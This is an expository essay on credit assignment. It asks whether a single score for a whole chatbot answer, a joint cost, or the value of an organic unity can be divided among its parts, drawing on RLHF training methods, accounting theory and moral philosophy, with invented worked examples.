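# Whether a Judgment of Overall Quality Can Be Divided Among the Parts of What Is Judged

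## One score for a whole answer, and the attempt to divide it

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to a result that comes only at the end. In chess, for example, it means working out which of a winning player's forty moves won the game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem in computing to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

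The problem now comes up daily in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A judge reads a finished answer and gives it one number for its quality, honesty or helpfulness, and the trainers have to turn that number into a correction for every word. Accountants have long faced a similar problem in dividing costs that several products share, and philosophers in asking whether the parts of a valuable whole have values of their own. In each case someone has a total and wants to know how much each part contributed, but it is an open question whether there is always an answer.

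### How one score reaches every token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text of T tokens as a product of these single steps:

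P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token after a given prefix. Training a policy means changing those probabilities.

The score comes from outside the policy. People can supply it, but they are slow and expensive, so trainers usually build a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to give a whole response one score. Usually, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the trainers adjust the reward model until its scores predict those choices. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a two-point lead gives a chance of about 88 percent. Where a program can check the final answer, as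 in school mathematics, a simple verifier often replaces the reward model and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Lambert phrases the question for a reward model of this kind as "How good is this whole answer?" The model processes the response to the end and then outputs a single number. That number isn't a sum of separate sentence scores, so there are no smaller scores to recover. It also has no natural zero. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. "Forty percent of the score" therefore means nothing until someone chooses a zero point.

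Training needs a number for each token, even if the trainer thinks the score for the whole response can't be divided. The standard method, the policy gradient, calculates how to shift the model's parameters to make each token in a response more likely after its prefix, then multiplies that shift by a number. *DRACO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on long tasks, explains that a positive number makes the token more likely in its context, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero leaves its likelihood unchanged.

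The simplest policy-gradient practice is to put the same number everywhere. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. The trainer then takes each response's score R, subtracts the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

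Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and one is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Engineers call this number the response's advantage, though the word has a more specific meaning for single tokens. Every token of the right attempt gets +1.73, including the commas and any phrase like "let me think about this".

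A single score can penalize good steps and reward irrelevant ones. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe a solution that sets up a problem correctly but gets the last step wrong, so GRPO penalizes the good steps along with the bad one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the opposite case, in which a solution succeeds because of one correct step in the middle and the update reinforces the irrelevant preamble just as strongly. The problem is worse in longer responses. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens on average for each problem of one mathematics competition, and models that work through long tasks with tools routinely pass 100,000. One wrong action near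 the start of such a task receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. The survey counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that try to assign credit more accurately.

Equal credit is less crude than it looks, though. A filler phrase turns up about as often in good responses as in bad ones, so over many samples the pushes up and the pushes down roughly cancel. A token that really raises the chance of success turns up more often in the responses that succeed. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) contains a proof of this. With large groups, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as an update that credits each token with its own effect on the chance of success, apart from a scaling factor for each prompt. (The proof leaves out some stabilizing terms that trainers add in practice.)

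Finer credit can also take more computation than it is worth. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that cuts a solution into segments and scores each one by sampling many continuations from its start and its end. Those continuations made up 91 percent of all the text the model generated in training. The finer reward led equal credit by 1.5 percentage points of accuracy after the same number of updates, but finished 14.3 points behind with the same amount of generated text. The models were small and the problems mathematical, so the result is weak evidence about training for helpfulness. It does show that training can work well when every token gets the same credit, even though that credit doesn't accurately describe what each token did.

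In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) writes equal credit as a weight of 1/T on each of T tokens, so the weights add up to one. This is reasonable as a training rule but silly as a statement about one particular solution, because it gives a comma as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### Four questions in one

Part of the trouble is the word "credit". Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen descriptions of the problem from the research literature, including the relevance of past decisions, the influence of an action on future rewards, and the assignment of credit or blame. They find that researchers agree on an informal idea but have no settled mathematical definition of it, and they do not claim to supply a final one. Zhang goes further and warns against collapsing several distinct quantities into one unspecified number called "credit". If credit just means the number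 assigned to a part, we also have to say what that number measures, because "how much did this part contribute?" can mean at least four different things.

One way to score the parts of an answer is to give each part a share of the total, so that the shares add up to the answer's score. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) proposes giving the sentences of a response nonnegative weights that add up to one, then multiplying each weight by the response's reward. It divides each sentence's share among its tokens in the same way. Because no weight can be negative, even a harmful sentence in a response with a positive reward receives at worst zero, so the good sentences' shares never have to add up to more than the total to offset it.

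Another approach is to measure the difference a part made by comparing the score with that part to the score with something else in its place, such as another sentence or nothing. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) applies this to single tokens. It trains a model to estimate the expected reward from each prefix, given other attempts at the same task and their outcomes. The change in the estimate from before a token to after it indicates what the token changed. In general, the differences that parts make need not add up to the total score.

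A teacher marking an essay usually looks for faults, rather than for the difference each part makes to the whole. Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of the whole, learn from similar labels: +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one, and −1 for an incorrect one. Lambert notes that these labels concern whether a step is correct and need not track whether the solution is heading for the right answer. If a student makes two sign errors that cancel, for example, both steps are faulty but the final answer is still right.

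The last question is which training weight produces the best model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) frames the task this way, as allocating "learning strength" among positions, with more for those where an update is expected to increase the reward more. One of the rules Lafuente-Mercado compares weights each token by how improbable it was under the policy. An improbable token may have helped the answer, hurt it or done neither, but the rule could still train well because improbable tokens are often places where the response could have gone another way.

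We can ask whether each of the four has a right answer. A credit is well defined if the facts fix it once someone has stated the question, so that informed people must reach the same number. It is conventional if the facts leave it open and people settle it by a choice they could reasonably have made differently. One number can involve both, since a mountain's height above sea level is well defined, but measuring from sea level is a convention. Conventions can still be useful, and every country needs one about which side of the road to drive on.

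A part's credit can also be well defined but unknown. Zhang constructs a case in which an action always matches a hidden coin toss and the reward is always 1. This record fits perfectly with a world in which the action raises the expected reward by a half, and also with one in which it lowers it by a half. The action has a definite effect in each world, but the record alone is not enough to tell which world is the real one. When two people disagree about how much credit a sentence deserves, they may lack evidence, or there may be no correct answer for evidence to establish.

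### An invented example

Suppose someone with a sore back asks a chatbot what to take, and the answer has three sentences:

- A: "Ibuprofen should help with the pain."
- B: "Do not take it together with blood thinners."
- C: "I hope you feel better soon."

This example and its scores are invented. A judge scores the full answer for helpfulness and also scores every shorter answer made by leaving out sentences, including a blank one.

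| Sentences in the answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

The judge's reasons are easy to guess. A alone names a useful drug, but following it could injure a reader who takes blood thinners. B alone warns against "it" without saying what "it" is. Together they give advice a reader can follow safely.

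Adding C to any of the four answers without it does not change the score. The separate scores of A and B add up to 3, but together they score 10. These scores are not additive, because the value of the whole does not equal the sum of the values of its parts. B adds 1 point to a blank page and 8 points to an answer that already contains A. This is an interaction, meaning that what one part adds depends on which other parts are present.

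The table has far more scores than a trainer normally gets. A trainer usually has only the bottom row, the 10 for the answer that the policy wrote. To fill in the other rows, someone must ask the judge to score answers that nobody gave. The number of rows doubles with each added sentence, so an answer of twenty sentences would need more than a million. The table also sets the zero point by giving the blank page a score of 0. If this answer beat its group average under GRPO, each token of "I hope you feel better soon" would get the same upward push as each token of the warning about blood thinners.

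Even when all eight rows are known, people disagree about how much credit A and B each deserve. The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas held that any split of a joint total is arbitrary, because no observation could show that one split is right and another wrong. Philosophers since G. E. Moore have disputed whether parts have fixed values of their own, given that a whole can be worth more than their sum. Measurement theorists reply that judgments of wholes can determine what each part contributes if the parts do not interact. Game theorists propose a few fairness axioms that only one division, the Shapley value, satisfies. It gives each part the average of what it adds over every order in which the parts could be added. Many reinforcement learning researchers don't divide the total, and instead ask how much difference a part made compared with a stated alternative. Engineers who only want a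 better model can ignore the dispute and keep whichever weights train the best model.

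## The accountants' case that dividing a joint total is arbitrary

A joint cost is a cost that a business incurs once for several products and can't trace to any one of them. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill gave the example of coal gas and coke, which come from the same coal in the same operation. A gasworks that wanted only one of them would have to spend just as much. Mill concluded that the cost of production determines how much the gas and coke must bring in together, which is the expenses plus an ordinary profit, but not how much should come from each.

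Economists usually measure a product's cost by its marginal cost, the extra amount the firm would spend to make one more unit. This can work for wool and mutton, because farmers can somewhat change the proportions in which they produce the two. It fails when the proportions are fixed, since nobody can then make more of one product without making more of the other. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research concluded in *Allocation Of Costs Among Products* (NBER, 1943) that economic theory has no rational principle for dividing a joint cost in that case. The committee doubted that proportions are ever absolutely fixed, but thought that changing them is often so expensive that they are effectively fixed.

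### Splitting the cost of a steer

In a chapter of *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg give the classic case, a packing house that divides the cost of a steer between its beef and its hide. Suppose the steer costs $1,500. It yields 450 pounds of beef, which sells for $1,960, and a 50-pound hide, which sells for $40. (These figures are invented.)

One standard method divides the cost in proportion to weight. The hide makes up a tenth of the weight, so it bears a tenth of the cost. Another standard method divides the cost in proportion to sales value, which assigns the hide 2 percent, its share of the revenue.

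| Method | Cost of beef | Cost of hide | Profit on beef | Profit on hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By weight | $1,350 | $150 | $610 | −$110 |
| By sales value | $1,470 | $30 | $490 | $10 |

The packer makes $500 on the steer either way. Allocating by weight makes him seem to lose $110 on every hide, but if he threw the hides away for that reason, he would be $40 worse off per steer. Biddle and Steinberg quote the economist George Stigler's warning that a firm acts irrationally if it lets such an allocation change how much of a product it makes. Allocating by sales value avoids this mistake, but only because it always gives both products the same profit margin, here 25 percent, so the packer can't use it to find out which product is more profitable.

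Accountants use a third method when one product matters much more than the others. They subtract the $40 the hide sells for from the cost of the steer and call the remaining $1,460 the cost of the beef. The NBER committee objected that a rise in the price of hides would then make beef look cheaper to produce, even if nothing had changed in the packing house. If the by-products sold for more than the whole steer cost, the beef would have a negative cost.

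Accounting rules don't require any one method. The international standard on inventories, in the text published by ICAB, the accountants' institute of Bangladesh, requires companies to divide such costs on a "rational and consistent basis" and gives relative sales value as one possibility. Consistency helps people compare one year's accounts with the next, but a company can apply any of the three methods consistently.

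Mill thought that demand settles the separate prices of joint products, such as coke and gas, when cost can't. The price of one rises and the price of the other falls until buyers take all of both. Jensen (1973), in *The Role of Cost in Pricing Joint Products*, explains that dividing the joint cost according to demand has an economic justification, but the firm can't use the division to set its best prices because it has to work out those prices first.

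Jensen found one exception. Suppose the packer processes all of the beef, tans some of the hides and sells the rest raw for $40 each. Each hide he tans costs him the $40 he could have sold it for raw, and the remaining $1,460 is the cost of the beef. The market price of raw hides determines this division, and the result agrees with the by-product method. I can't think of a comparable market for the separate sentences of a chatbot's answer.

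### Thomas's argument

Arthur Thomas found the same problem far beyond beef and hides. He made his case in two studies for the American Accounting Association, *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and *The Allocation Problem: Part Two* (1974). His main example was depreciation, which spreads the cost of a long-lasting asset over the years a company uses it. A company that buys a delivery van for three years of use has to decide how much of the price to charge to each year.

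Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, reconstructs the argument. Some accountants choose the yearly amounts by a formula with no theory behind it, so those amounts are arbitrary. Others match the amounts to the revenue the van brings in each year. Thomas did not object to this for an asset that earns money independently of everything else. But a van earns nothing without a driver, fuel and goods to deliver. The company would lose all the revenue if it lost any one of these inputs, so all the revenue could be credited to each of them. Because the inputs interact, no unique relation of cause and effect ties a particular part of the revenue to the van. Many ways of dividing the revenue, and therefore the cost, fit the facts equally well, and Thomas concluded that they are all equally justifiable.

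He called such an allocation arbitrary, meaning that nobody can give a conclusive reason for preferring it to its rivals, and incorrigible, meaning that no observation could confirm or refute it. A packer who records a hide's weight wrongly can weigh it again, but if one accountant says the hide cost $150 and another says $30, no measurement could show who is right. More evidence would not help, whereas in Zhang's case of the hidden coin toss, an experimenter could settle the matter by changing the action and watching the reward.

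Some allocations are more arbitrary than others. Thomas measured this by the range of ambiguity, which is how far the amount assigned to one recipient can vary with the choice of method. The hide's cost ranges from $30 to $150, and the beef's from $1,350 to $1,470. Both ranges are $120 wide, but that is a small part of the beef's cost, while the hide's highest cost is five times its lowest. The range also depends on which methods people take seriously. If someone showed that weight is a bad basis for costing hides, the top of the hide's range would fall to $40.

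### Which project came second?

Callen illustrates the problem with two investment projects. The larger costs $1,000 and brings in $278, $450 and $500 over three years. The smaller costs $500 and brings in $94, $250 and $250. A firm that undertakes both pays $1,484, which is $16 less than the projects cost separately. It takes in $450, $750 and $800, which is more each year than they would bring in separately.

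To find a year's depreciation, Callen takes the cash from that year and subtracts a return on the money still tied up in the project. The rate of return is the one at which the project's cash exactly repays its cost. For the larger project that rate is 10 percent, so the first year's depreciation is $278 − $100 = $178. The same calculation gives $54 for the smaller project and $227 for the pair. But $178 and $54 add to $232, not $227, so the firm can't charge each project the depreciation calculated for it alone.

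The firm could instead charge one project its separate amount and treat the other as an addition, which bears whatever is left. This gives two sets of figures:

| Year | Both projects | Larger project, counted first | Smaller project, as the addition | Smaller project, counted first | Larger project, as the addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $227 | $178 | $49 | $54 | $173 |
| 2 | $561 | $367 | $194 | $215 | $346 |
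| 3 | $696 | $455 | $241 | $231 | $465 |

Over the three years, the whole $16 saving goes to whichever project the firm counts as the addition. If the firm starts both on the same day, nothing about the projects makes either one the addition. The amounts are small, since the choice never changes a project's charge by more than $21 in a year. Callen says the firm could just as reasonably give each project half, which would cut the larger project's second-year charge to about $280. That seems harder to defend, because the larger project costs twice as much, but it shows how quickly the range of possible charges can widen.

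Unlike the packer, who has never seen a steer without a hide, Callen's firm knows what each project would cost and earn alone, as well as what the two cost and earn together. It still can't determine how much of the total belongs to each.

### Dividing the ten points

The answer about back pain puts a trainer in the same position as Callen's firm. Sentence A (the ibuprofen) scores 2 alone, sentence B (the warning) scores 1 alone, the two together score 10, and sentence C (the good wishes) never changes the score. Here are some ways to give credit to the three sentences:

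| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add A before B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Add B before A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Remove one sentence at a time | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 |

If A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and B then raises it from 2 to 10. If B comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and A then raises it from 1 to 10. C's position makes no difference. A's range of ambiguity is therefore 2 to 9, and B's is 1 to 8. Which sentence looks more important also depends on the order, since B gets four times as much credit as A when A comes first, and A gets nine times as much as B when B comes first.

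The disagreement is over the 7 points that A and B earn only together, which are credited to whichever sentence comes second. Removing either sentence loses all 7, so removing one at a time counts them twice, and the last row adds up to 17. That row correctly shows how much the answer would lose without each sentence, but its figures can't be shares of 10.

Asking the judge more questions wouldn't help, because the table already covers every combination of the three sentences, and both orders are consistent with every score in it. A trainer could use the order in which the chatbot wrote the sentences, A before B. But the judge scored the finished answer, so someone would still have to decide that the later sentence should get the points that required both.

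C gets 0 under every method except equal shares. Equal shares are the closest thing here to dividing a steer by weight, because they don't depend on how any sentence affected the score.

### What the replies concede

Companies went on allocating costs regardless. Biddle and Steinberg describe a 1968 survey by Mautz and Skousen in which 306 of 346 firms divided central costs, such as research, advertising and administration, among their divisions. More than 73 percent of the firms used more than one method. Mautz and Skousen then looked closely at six diversified firms and found that changing the method could change which divisions appeared to be doing best. In a later survey of 123 large firms, the most common reason managers gave for allocating these costs was to remind division heads that the costs existed and that someone had to cover them.

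In *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979), Jerold Zimmerman asked why sensible people would keep allocating costs when economists considered it pointless, and suggested two reasons. A charge for overheads works like a fixed tax on a manager, who then has less to spend on comforts at the firm's expense. A charge can also stand in for a cost that is hard to observe. If a university pays a flat fee for a long-distance telephone line, one more call adds nothing to the bill, but it may keep a colleague waiting. Charging callers part of the fee discourages the less important calls.

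One problem with the tax explanation, as Zimmerman himself noted, is that managers who dislike the tax can look for another job. Cohen and Loeb (1987), in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation*, repeat another objection, from the accounting scholar Stanley Baiman, that the tax has no connection with the size of the joint cost, or even with whether there is one. Their own model does better on this point. In it, head office supplies a product to several divisions without knowing how profitable each division is or how hard its manager works. Cohen and Loeb prove that some full division of the cost leaves the firm better off than no division, though the firm can't find that division from the proof. They also give a method that the firm could use, but its charges need not add up to the total cost.

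This is a good defence of the practice, but it doesn't refute Thomas's argument. Zimmerman doesn't claim that a department's charge equals the part of the cost that the department caused, and Thomas agreed that an arbitrary allocation can be very useful for a specific purpose. The firm can also test whether an allocation serves its purpose by checking whether its profits rise, and some allocations will do better than others. According to *Efficient Cost Allocation*, a later theoretical paper in Management Science, any efficient rule has to reflect how the firm's costs behave.

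Leonard Eckel challenged Thomas more directly in *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations* (1976). He thought Thomas had assumed that traditional accounts make claims about market values, and he rejected the conclusion that accountants must therefore stop allocating. He argued that they could instead redefine income so that exactly one method would meet the objective. This in effect concedes much of Thomas's case, that the existing idea of income doesn't single out a method. Thomas replied that the two of them agreed on the main points, and that allocation theory was a "wretched mess".

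Eckel's remedy would also work for the three sentences. If a trainer defines credit as what each sentence adds to the sentences before it, then A gets 2 and B gets 8, and any other result is a mistake. But the trainer still chose that definition, and a different one would have given A a credit of 9.

Biddle and Steinberg attack a different version of the argument. They take Thomas to reason that no single method suits every decision, so the choice of a method must be arbitrary. They reply that this doesn't follow, and that managers can use different allocations for different decisions. They are right, but this doesn't answer the argument from interaction, because a manager with a separate allocation for every decision would still not know how much of the revenue the van had earned.

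Grinyer and Kouhy still called the problem unresolved in *Matching and incorrigibility* (1993), almost twenty years after Thomas's second study. They proposed gradual changes within accepted accounting principles, which they hoped would alleviate it. Callen instead argued that three axioms single out one division, the Shapley value, but he granted that Thomas is "probably correct" if no uniquely justifiable scheme exists.

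### Parts that do not interact

Thomas's argument does not hold where the parts work independently. Suppose A and B together had scored 3 instead of 10. A would then add 2 points whether it came before or after B, and B would add 1. Removing the sentences one at a time would also give 2 and 1, and these figures would add up to the total. The judge's scores would contradict a claim that each sentence had added 1.5 points.

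Even in the original example, the argument doesn't show that every division is equally good. C adds nothing, so equal shares give the wrong figure if credit means what a sentence added to the score. Someone may give C a third of the points for another reason, such as simplicity, but then the 3.33 doesn't measure what C added. Thomas's conclusion that all allocations are equally justifiable holds at most for the 7 points that A and B earn together.

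Callen thought independence was rare in business, because few projects would bring in the same cash without the firm's other assets. Many sentences also depend on their neighbours, as B does on A.

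## Whether the parts of a valuable whole have values of their own

Unlike accountants, who start with a total and look for each part's share, philosophers have mostly started with the parts. They have asked whether the parts of a valuable thing have values of their own, and whether those values change when the parts are combined.

The modern debate began with G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. Moore was writing about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from anything it leads to.

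Moore's main example was the experience of seeing something beautiful. He thought this experience very valuable, although a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value or none. He concluded that the observer's consciousness alone can't account for the difference, because people are also conscious of dull things, and those experiences aren't worth much. The great value appears only when someone is conscious of something beautiful.

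Adding something bad can improve a whole. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful. Moore thought punishment could work this way. The crime and the criminal's suffering are both bad, but he held that the two together can be better than the crime alone.

Moore distinguished a part from a means. A train ticket to a gallery is a means to seeing a painting, and a visitor who loses the ticket on arrival can still have the whole experience. The painting is part of that experience, which cannot exist without it. Yet an unseen painting may have no more intrinsic value than the ticket. Moore thought it a mistake to infer that a part must be valuable because the whole is, like inferring that each of two stones is two because there are two of them.

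Moore also insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), this followed from his view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, not on its relations to other things. If two things are worth a and b separately, and combining them creates a further value c, the total is a + b + c. Moore assigned c to the whole, so the parts are still worth a and b.

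An answer about back pain is good because of what it does for the reader, so its helpfulness isn't intrinsic value, but it can exceed the sum of its parts' values in the same way. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) mentions a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than either is alone. Similarly, 7 of the answer's 10 points depend on having both sentence A (the ibuprofen) and sentence B (the warning). On Moore's view, those 7 points belong to neither sentence, so each sentence has a definite value of its own, but these values don't add up to the score.

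### Where the extra value goes

Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, compares Moore's reading of the principle with one that Christine Korsgaard has defended. On Korsgaard's reading, a part can change its value when it joins a whole, so the whole needs no extra value. Kant, for example, thought happiness was good only when a person with a good will has it. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also holds that a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context.

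Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same total. Whatever value Moore assigns to the whole, someone else can assign to one of the parts instead:

| Reading | A | B | The answer as a whole | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sentences keep their values | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| A gains value beside B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B gains value beside A | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The last two rows contain the same figures as the two orders of adding the sentences, which Thomas's argument treats as equally justifiable.

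The choice sometimes affects how people should feel about a part, even if it looks like bookkeeping. If deserved suffering became purely good, the right response to it would be simple joy. The Stanford entry suggests that a better response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with sorrow at the pain, which fits Moore's view that the pain stays bad. Malicious pleasure seems to favour the opposing view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, Moore's approach keeps the pleasure good and makes the whole bad enough to outweigh it. But it is hard to see anything to be glad about when someone enjoys another person's suffering.

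A judge's feelings about sentence B don't show whether it has a value of its own. The judge may be glad that the answer contains the warning, but only because sentence A has just recommended the drug. All three rows of the table are compatible with this reaction.

Dancy defends his reading by appealing to a link between values and reasons. Campbell Brown (2007), in *Two kinds of holism about values*, thinks that Moore's reading preserves a link of this kind. Brown also sees no need for the additional values that Dancy gives a thing as a part of various wholes, beyond the value it has on its own.

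Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore’s Value Invariabilism vs Dancy’s Variabilism*, replies that Moore's reading is just as complicated. Suppose a man enjoys believing that a colleague admires him. The pleasure seems better if she does admire him than if she loathes him. Someone who lets values vary, as Dancy does, can rate the same pleasure at +5 when she admires him and −5 when she loathes him. Moore has to keep it at +5 in both cases and give separate values to two larger things, say +20 to the pleasure together with her admiration and −10 to the pleasure together with her loathing. For each new setting that matters, Dancy has to add another value for the pleasure, while Moore has to add another object to evaluate. Fletcher calls this a stand-off, though he thinks Dancy may have the advantage because his account doesn't have to change what people think they are evaluating.

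Anyone who holds that the parts can change value also has to say which part changed. Roderick Chisholm imagined two beautiful paintings that are exactly alike and a beautiful piece of music. Looking at either painting may be slightly better than hearing the music. But for someone who will look at one of the paintings anyway, the music may be a better addition than the other painting, because it offers variety. Either the music gained value or the second painting lost some, and we can't tell which from the comparison. Callen's firm had the same difficulty deciding which of its two projects had produced the saving.

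The choice of reading matters to a trainer who wants a number for B, since that number could be 1 or 8 depending on the reading. Someone who only needs the value of the whole can use either one.

### The additive fallacy

People often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels used this method to question the view that killing is morally worse than letting someone die. He imagined two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he dies. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either.

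In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) called this kind of reasoning a contrast argument. As Brown explains, Kagan objected that it relies on the unstated assumption that value is additive. If a factor's contribution depends on the other factors present, the factor may contribute nothing in the drowning cases and a great deal in a hospital.

The scores for the back-pain answer show how such an argument can fail. The warning adds 1 point to a blank page but 8 points after sentence A, so we can't infer from the first score that it is worth 1 point in any answer. Sentence C, "I hope you feel better soon", adds nothing here, but it might be the best line in a reply to a frightened patient who already has all the medical advice she needs.

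Brown illustrates the point with a version of Kant's view, on which happiness is good for the virtuous to have and bad for the vicious to have. He gives these values to the four possible cases:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

On Kant's view, happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row. Using a contrast argument to reject this view simply because the two differences aren't equal would assume what needs to be proved, since Kant's view is that they aren't equal.

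### Doubts about organic unities

Some apparent organic unities are plain sums when we describe the parts differently. Graham Oddie, whose work Brown discusses, replaces happiness in the Kantian example with getting what one deserves. The happy virtuous person and the unhappy vicious person both get what they deserve. With Brown's figures, virtue is then worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, and all four values are sums.

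Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, raises a similar doubt about the idea that activities such as reading poetry have much more value when combined with pleasure. Someone who enjoys chocolate while reading a poem has both poetry and pleasure but not the extra value, because the pleasure has to be in the poem. Hurka argues that what matters is whether the pleasure fits its object. If a fitting pleasure is good in its own right, the whole may be worth no more than the sum of its parts.

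Oddie's method doesn't work for the back-pain answer. Sentence C never affects the score, so only four cases matter, with scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0. Two yes-or-no features can account for four scores by addition only if the scores split into two pairs with equal totals. The Kantian values do, since 6 + 0 = 4 + 2. The three ways of pairing the answer's scores give totals of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, or 12 and 1.

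Redescribing sentence B could still remove some of the interaction, since its "it" means ibuprofen only because A comes first. Dancy extends his view to language, and here the setting does seem to change what the part means. Moore could answer as he did about a severed arm, which he thought was only partly the same thing as the living arm. On that approach, the warning about ibuprofen and the same words on a blank page are two different things, each with a fixed value. If B named the drug, it would probably score more than 1 alone. But it still wouldn't recommend anything for the pain, and A would be dangerous without B.

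Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, doubts that the standard examples are organic unities. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain, and this is worth −10. If John's being pleased is worth +5 and no other part has any value, Moore has to add −15 for the whole to reach that total. Zimmerman suggests that the −15 might instead come from an overlooked part, such as the fact that John's emotion is inappropriate. W. D. Ross had objected to a move of this kind, saying that the relation between the elements of a whole can't fairly be called another element.

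Zimmerman prefers to say that John's being pleased, described no further, has no value, not even zero. The description leaves out too much, because John could be pleased at a friend's success or at Mary's pain. Zimmerman calls such a state evaluatively inadequate. If only the fuller state has a value, malicious pleasure has no good part that the badness of the whole must outweigh.

Noah Lemos objected that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, even without more detail, so both must have some value. Zimmerman replies that we prefer the first because of the fuller states that the two descriptions partly describe. Compassion is harder for him to explain, because a compassionate person's pain still seems bad. Here he again looks for an overlooked part, and suggests that the pain's appropriateness may balance its badness. He has no argument that it does, but knows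 of no good reason to deny it.

Moore's definition is also problematic because it assumes that values can meaningfully be added. Under a stricter definition, which needs only rankings, a whole is an organic unity when adding the same thing to two others reverses which of them is better, as in Chisholm's example of the paintings and the music. The scores for the back-pain answer contain no such reversal, but one more sentence could produce one. Suppose "Rest for a day or two" scores 2 alone and 5 together with A. It scores higher than the warning when each is alone, by 2 to 1, but lower when each follows A, by 5 to 10. No fixed values that add up could explain both results, because that sentence would have to be worth both more and less than the warning.

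Examples like this make it hard to believe that the value of every whole is just the sum of the values of its obvious parts. Zimmerman leaves open whether organic unities exist, and he admits that the answer may matter little. People on both sides usually agree about what the wholes are worth, and those are the values with practical consequences.

### When additivity matters

Brown argues that whether values add up is an important question for some kinds of parts and an empty one for others.

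He begins with propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. One proposition is part of another if the second entails it. "She is happy" is part of "she is virtuous and happy", and so is the vaguer claim "she is virtuous or happy". If v(X) is the value of X's being true, the obvious rule for adding values is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

Brown calls the rule v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y) naive additivity. It can't be right, because Y might be the same proposition as X. "X and X" means the same as X, so the rule gives v(X) = 2v(X), which would make the value of everything zero. The mistake is counting the same thing twice. This also happens in the Kantian example, since "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" share the part "she is virtuous or happy".

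A better rule adds to X only what Y rules out that X hasn't already ruled out:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

This rule doesn't conflict with Kant's view. Brown proves that whatever values someone gives to wholes, by which he means complete descriptions of a case, there are values for the smallest parts that add up to them. Each smallest part rules out exactly one case. If there are n cases and their values add up to S, the part that rules out a case worth v gets S/(n − 1) − v.

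We can apply this to the back-pain answer, again without sentence C. There are four cases, and their scores add up to 13, so each part gets 13/3 minus the score of the case it rules out:

| Smallest part | Value |
| --- | --- |
| The answer is not blank | 4.33 |
| The answer is not A alone | 2.33 |
| The answer is not B alone | 3.33 |
| The answer is not A and B together | −5.67 |

The first three parts are true of the full answer, and their values add up to 10, apart from rounding. The first, third and fourth are true of A alone, and their values add up to 2. The score is therefore additive in this sense even though A and B interact. The trainer can't use this result, because "the answer is not A alone" isn't a piece of the text that the model can be trained to write more often.

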